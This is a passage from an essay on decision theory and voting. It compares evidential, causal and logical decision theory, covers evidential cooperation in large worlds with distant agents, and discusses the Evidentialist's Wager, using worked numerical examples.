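*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that an exact balance is unlikely, which is true, but a near balance could be enough to keep her at home. Suppose the rival also has four million supporters, and their turnout is as uncertain as her own side's was before the polls. If the two turnouts are unrelated, her vote raises her candidate's chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. If the turnouts have a correlation of 0.8, her vote is evidence of 40,000 extra votes for her side and 32,000 for the other, so the chance rises by about 2.5 points and EDT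 gives voting a value of +$15.

The expected lead has fallen by four-fifths, but the rise in the chance of winning has fallen by only about half. When the two turnouts move together, the margin is more predictable, so each extra vote of lead is more likely to matter. EDT recommends staying at home only if the correlation exceeds about 0.97. This objection is therefore weaker than it looks on its own, but it is much stronger when combined with good polls. If she knows each side's turnout to within half a point and the correlation is still 0.8, the chance of winning rises by a quarter of a point and EDT values voting at about −$7.50.

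The paper allows that EDT would instead recommend abstaining if a voter's staying home were evidence that more of her opponents than of her like-minded voters were staying home. That could happen if her side's campaign mostly energised the other side, although she would need to know a lot about both sides to be confident of it.

### Could EDT tell someone to vote for the worse candidate?

The same paper describes an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and finds that she always votes for the loser. If that record is a reliable guide, the better candidate is more likely to win given that she votes for the worse one, so EDT recommends voting for the worse one. The paper accepts this result as odd but unsurprising, since EDT judges acts by what they indicate.

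It adds that EDT can't give this advice to most people. If one person out of ten always chose differently from the other nine, each of those nine would still agree with eight people and disagree with one. More generally, if everyone in a group is equally likely to vote for a given candidate, then one person's vote for that candidate can indicate, on average over the group, at most one fewer vote for the candidate among all the others. A stronger negative correlation would give the total vote a negative variance, which is impossible. Positive correlations have no such limit, which is why a vote can indicate 40,000 others.

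By chance alone, thousands of people in a large country will have a record of backing losers so, like a record of backing winners, it is poor evidence. EDT's advice to vote for the worse candidate would therefore almost never apply in practice. The advice still counts against EDT for anyone who thinks following it would be absurd even if the record were a reliable guide. CDT would recommend that a voter with such a record choose the better candidate or stay at home.

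### Logical decision theory

Some critics think that EDT makes the case for voting too weak. They favour logical decision theory (LDT), which treats a person's decision as determining what everyone who uses the same way of deciding will do. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* applies LDT to elections and concludes that a person should vote if she belongs to a group with similar goals and correlated decisions, and the value of the group's chance of swinging the election outweighs the combined burden of voting.

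In the example after the polls, where EDT gave −$2, suppose that 10,000 supporters decide exactly as she does and that the race would be level without them. Their votes together raise their candidate's chance of winning by about 19 points, so each gains about $180 after paying the $10. With 500 such supporters, each would roughly break even, and with 100, each would spend $10 to gain $2.

A follower of EDT who believed those 10,000 people existed, but didn't know what they had decided, would do the same calculation and vote. EDT and LDT differ when she does know. Defenders of LDT compare a voter who has seen past turnout figures to a player in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Once the player can see the million, taking one box is no longer evidence that it is there, so EDT recommends taking both. LDT still recommends taking one, because the predictor's guess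 depended on how she decides.

The comparison is too strong for most elections. Past turnout doesn't reveal what people like her are doing today, so her own vote can still give her evidence about theirs. The comparison fits better if she learns at seven in the evening that the other 10,000 have all voted. Her own vote then gives her no further evidence about them, and EDT gives her no reason to vote beyond the small chance of being pivotal. LDT could still recommend voting, on the grounds that her decision and theirs result from the same reasoning.

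LDT's recommendation also depends on the size of the group, and the theory's defenders haven't settled who belongs to it. No two voters reason in exactly the same way, and very few have heard of LDT. The group may be too small to matter if it includes only people who vote because of the theory, but it could contain millions if it includes everyone who thinks that people like them ought to turn out.

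## Does the same reasoning support cooperation with distant agents?

A New Jersey voter's choice may be evidence about the choices of Pennsylvania voters whom she will never meet or influence. Distance makes no difference to this kind of evidence. If the universe contains other planets where people reason as she does, her choices may be evidence about theirs too, even though no signal could ever pass between them. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to promote the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents do the same.

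### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld (2017) set out the proposal in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. The argument has four main premises:

1. Agents who reason alike tend to choose alike, so one agent's choice is evidence about the others' choices.
2. The universe contains a vast number of agents, and some of them reason as we do.
3. Some of these agents have different goals from ours, and care about what happens in our part of the universe as we may care about theirs.
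4. Agents can sometimes do a lot for each other's goals at little cost to their own.

If all four are true, an agent who promotes other agents' goals gets evidence that those agents are promoting hers, and she can expect to gain more than she gives up.

Oesterheld illustrates the first premise with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each decide, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Taking the $5 is the dominant choice, but each player gets $38 if they all give and only $5 if they all take. Hofstadter argued that people who know they reason alike should give, because they will all reach the same answer. He called this superrationality. (When he tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them took the money.)

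The players don't have to be exact copies. Under EDT, giving is better if each of the other 19 players is at least 14 percentage points more likely to give if one player gives than if that player doesn't, since 19 × $2 × 0.14 is a little over $5. Weak correlations add up across many players, as they do among voters. With a million other players, a difference of a thousandth of a percentage point would be more than enough.

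This is why the second premise matters. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents make decisions unrelated to ours. If that leaves a billion agents, and our cooperation is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. These figures are illustrative, but many cosmologists think that the universe is far larger than what we can see, and it may be infinite.

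The third premise rules out agents who care only about their own planet, because nothing we do here could matter to them. To illustrate the fourth, Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it by one more unit, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents who value other things, such as art. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a fascinating world that is full of suffering. The art lover could make her world slightly more interesting, or relieve suffering while giving up little that she values. If the two reason alike and both help, each does far better by her own standards. CDT gives neither a reason to help, because neither can affect what the other does.

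### Choosing a compromise

The suffering reducer and the art lover face symmetric choices, so what each should do is clear. With many value systems and unequal resources, agents would also have to settle on the same compromise without talking to each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of all parties' gains compared with having no deal. Because it follows from a few plausible axioms, agents might arrive at it independently.

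In Treutlein's model, when there are very many agents, one agent's own sacrifice is negligible. Cooperation benefits her values if she can expect to gain more from cooperators with other values than she loses when agents who share her values cooperate too. Suppose that half of the billion agents in Oesterheld's example are suffering reducers and half are art lovers. If a suffering reducer's choice to help is evidence of 5 million more helpers in each group, and each art lover who helps is worth 100 units to her, she gains 500 million units. She loses 5 million because the 5 million other suffering reducers who help give up one unit each.

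To show that such cooperation is coherent, Treutlein extends the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent takes the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on her taking it. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. If the agents' choices are independent, only ordinary Nash equilibria remain, and in Treutlein's main model that means everyone pursues her own values. But Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so the standard is very permissive. It allows cooperation among agents with the right beliefs, but it doesn't show that anyone should have those beliefs.

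A compromise might also be unstable. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash bargaining solution gives three agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67 units, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Voters who favour the same candidate avoid these complications because they already know what they want from each other.

### Are distant agents like voters?

Oesterheld mentions voting twice. A footnote cites Ahmed's discussion of large elections as a realistic case where large numbers of agents make the difference between CDT and EDT clear. An appendix quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who suggested that people may already reason this way when they ask, "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?" Treutlein doesn't discuss voting, but lists Dhami and al-Nowaihi's evidential equilibria among similar concepts. Neither compares voters with distant agents in any detail.

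Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth. There are relatively few of them, they usually have better evidence about each other, and they can reward cooperation and punish defection. Elections are a partial exception because millions of people take part and a secret ballot makes it hard to reward or punish anyone for their vote.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a voter benefits from resembling people who share her goal, while an agent in ECL needs to resemble agents with different values, because those who share her values can only join her in making sacrifices. Some ways of pursuing her own values would even resemble an election where both sides turn out. In Treutlein's example of moral advocacy, someone who campaigns for her own values gets evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs, and their efforts may cancel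 out.

The correlation may not extend to agents with different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the example above, helping would still be worthwhile if the suffering reducer's choice were 50 times better evidence about other suffering reducers than about art lovers, but not if it were more than 100 times better. The argument for ECL can therefore tolerate a large imbalance when helpers give up very little, but only a much smaller one when the benefit is just two or three times what they give up.

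The case for cooperation is in one way stronger with distant agents than with voters, because nobody can poll agents beyond the observable universe. Oesterheld imagines a player in Hofstadter's game who is about to post a card saying that she will give. A postal worker whose predictions have almost always been right tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will take the money. Her choice now gives her almost no further evidence about them, so under EDT she should take it too. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power." Good polls can weaken a voter's reason to vote in the same way.

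The same ignorance makes the correlation much harder to estimate. A voter can use past turnout to judge how uncertain she should be about people like her, but nobody has observed a distant agent. Treutlein lists as open problems how to assess such correlations among humans and which agents belong in the comparison. The 1 percentage point in Oesterheld's example is therefore much more of a guess than the corresponding figure for an election.

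Large numbers also help with an objection to the case for voting, which is that someone who acts because of EDT learns mainly about others who accept EDT. If one in 10,000 of a candidate's four million supporters reasons this way, there are only 400 such people. Even if they all did as the voter did, their votes would add less than a dollar to the value of voting in the $80 example. But in a large enough universe, one in 10,000 agents could still be billions of agents.

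### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who thinks CDT is probably right may still give EDT some chance. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favoured one. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should generally follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely, because more is at stake if EDT is right.

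Their main example is a Newcomb problem with a 99 percent reliable predictor, where one dose of a life-saving cure replaces the thousand dollars and ten doses replace the million. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. Under EDT, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives, because it saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1. One way to combine the theories is to weight each theory's expected value by the player's credence in it. If she gives EDT only a 1 percent chance of being right, she should take both boxes, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8.

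This result can reverse if other agents face the same choice. Her choice doesn't affect theirs, so the difference under CDT is still one life. Under EDT the difference grows, because her choice is evidence about how many lives they save, and an altruist cares about those lives too. If taking one box is evidence that each of the others is 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 of them are enough to make taking one box worthwhile. They expect far more than that to exist, since by one estimate Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

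They don't discuss voting, but the method applies to it easily. In the example before the polls, the benefit of voting was $80 under EDT and almost nothing under CDT, and the cost was $10 under both. If *q* is the voter's credence in EDT, voting is worthwhile when

*q* × $80 > $10, that is, when *q* > 1/8.

So she should vote even if she is 85 percent confident in CDT. After the polls, the benefit under EDT was only $8, so even certainty in EDT could not justify the $10 cost.

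This version of the wager works even for a selfish voter, because all the correlated votes help decide a single result that she cares about. A selfish player in the cure game, by contrast, would gain nothing from the lives that other players save.

An altruist in a swing state usually doesn't need the wager, because voting is already worthwhile under CDT, but one in a safe state might. In the earlier safe-state example, her vote had a benefit of $64 million under EDT and a cost of $400,000 in everyone's time. Under CDT, it had almost no benefit and cost her $10. On these figures, she should vote if she thinks EDT has more than about a 1 in 6 million chance of being right.

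### Should stakes decide between theories?

That last result may make the wager look less attractive, because she would be acting on a theory she almost completely rejects. MacAskill and colleagues initially recommend hedging when the two theories' stakes are very different and the credences in them are fairly similar. But they also argue that in an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value, *any* credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour acting on it. This method compares larger and larger regions around the agent, and as these regions expand, the stakes under EDT keep growing while those under CDT stay the same. They acknowledge that the method conflicts with the very plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

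Some philosophers reject hedging and think a person should simply follow the theory she finds most likely. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box is empty. CDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while EDT favours taking one by $980,000. Someone with 90 percent credence in CDT has nothing to lose by taking one box, so it seems foolish not to. This is a good argument for giving EDT some weight when CDT is indifferent, but it doesn't show how much weight to give it when the theories conflict. A rule for weighing them would be another decision theory, which a person could also doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

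It is also unclear whether anyone can compare stakes across theories. MacAskill and colleagues answer that EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so a victory worth $1,000 to a voter is worth $1,000 whichever theory is right. They deny that this biases the comparison in favour of EDT, since the stakes can also be smaller under EDT. In their example, a donor has $10,000 at stake under CDT, but her evil twin makes the same choices and gives half as much to a cause that undoes her work, which leaves only $4,800 at stake under EDT.

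The shared scale is convincing for outcomes, but a critic could deny that $80 of expected good news is as strong a reason to act as $80 of expected effects. If the voter instead rescaled the theories so that her decision had equal stakes under each, she would follow the one she thought more likely.

The wager also assumes that correlated agents mostly add to the good she hopes for, but some might tend to do the opposite of what she does. Oesterheld replies that negative correlation is limited in the same way as it was for voters. That limit doesn't apply to evil twins, who make the *same* choice for opposite ends. An election has many of them, since the other candidate's supporters also turn out for reasons like hers.

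MacAskill and colleagues say that it would be a striking coincidence if the helpful and harmful agents balanced exactly, and that any imbalance raises the stakes under EDT. But someone using EDT also has to know which group is larger. If she thinks it equally likely that there are a million more helpful agents or a million more harmful ones, the two possibilities cancel out when she calculates expected value. A voter can study both sides' turnout to find out, but someone thinking about distant agents has much less evidence.

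She might argue that agents who reason as she does probably tend to share her values, because she is the only such agent she knows of and she has those values. This argument would support the wager but weaken ECL, which depends on her choices being evidence about agents with different values.
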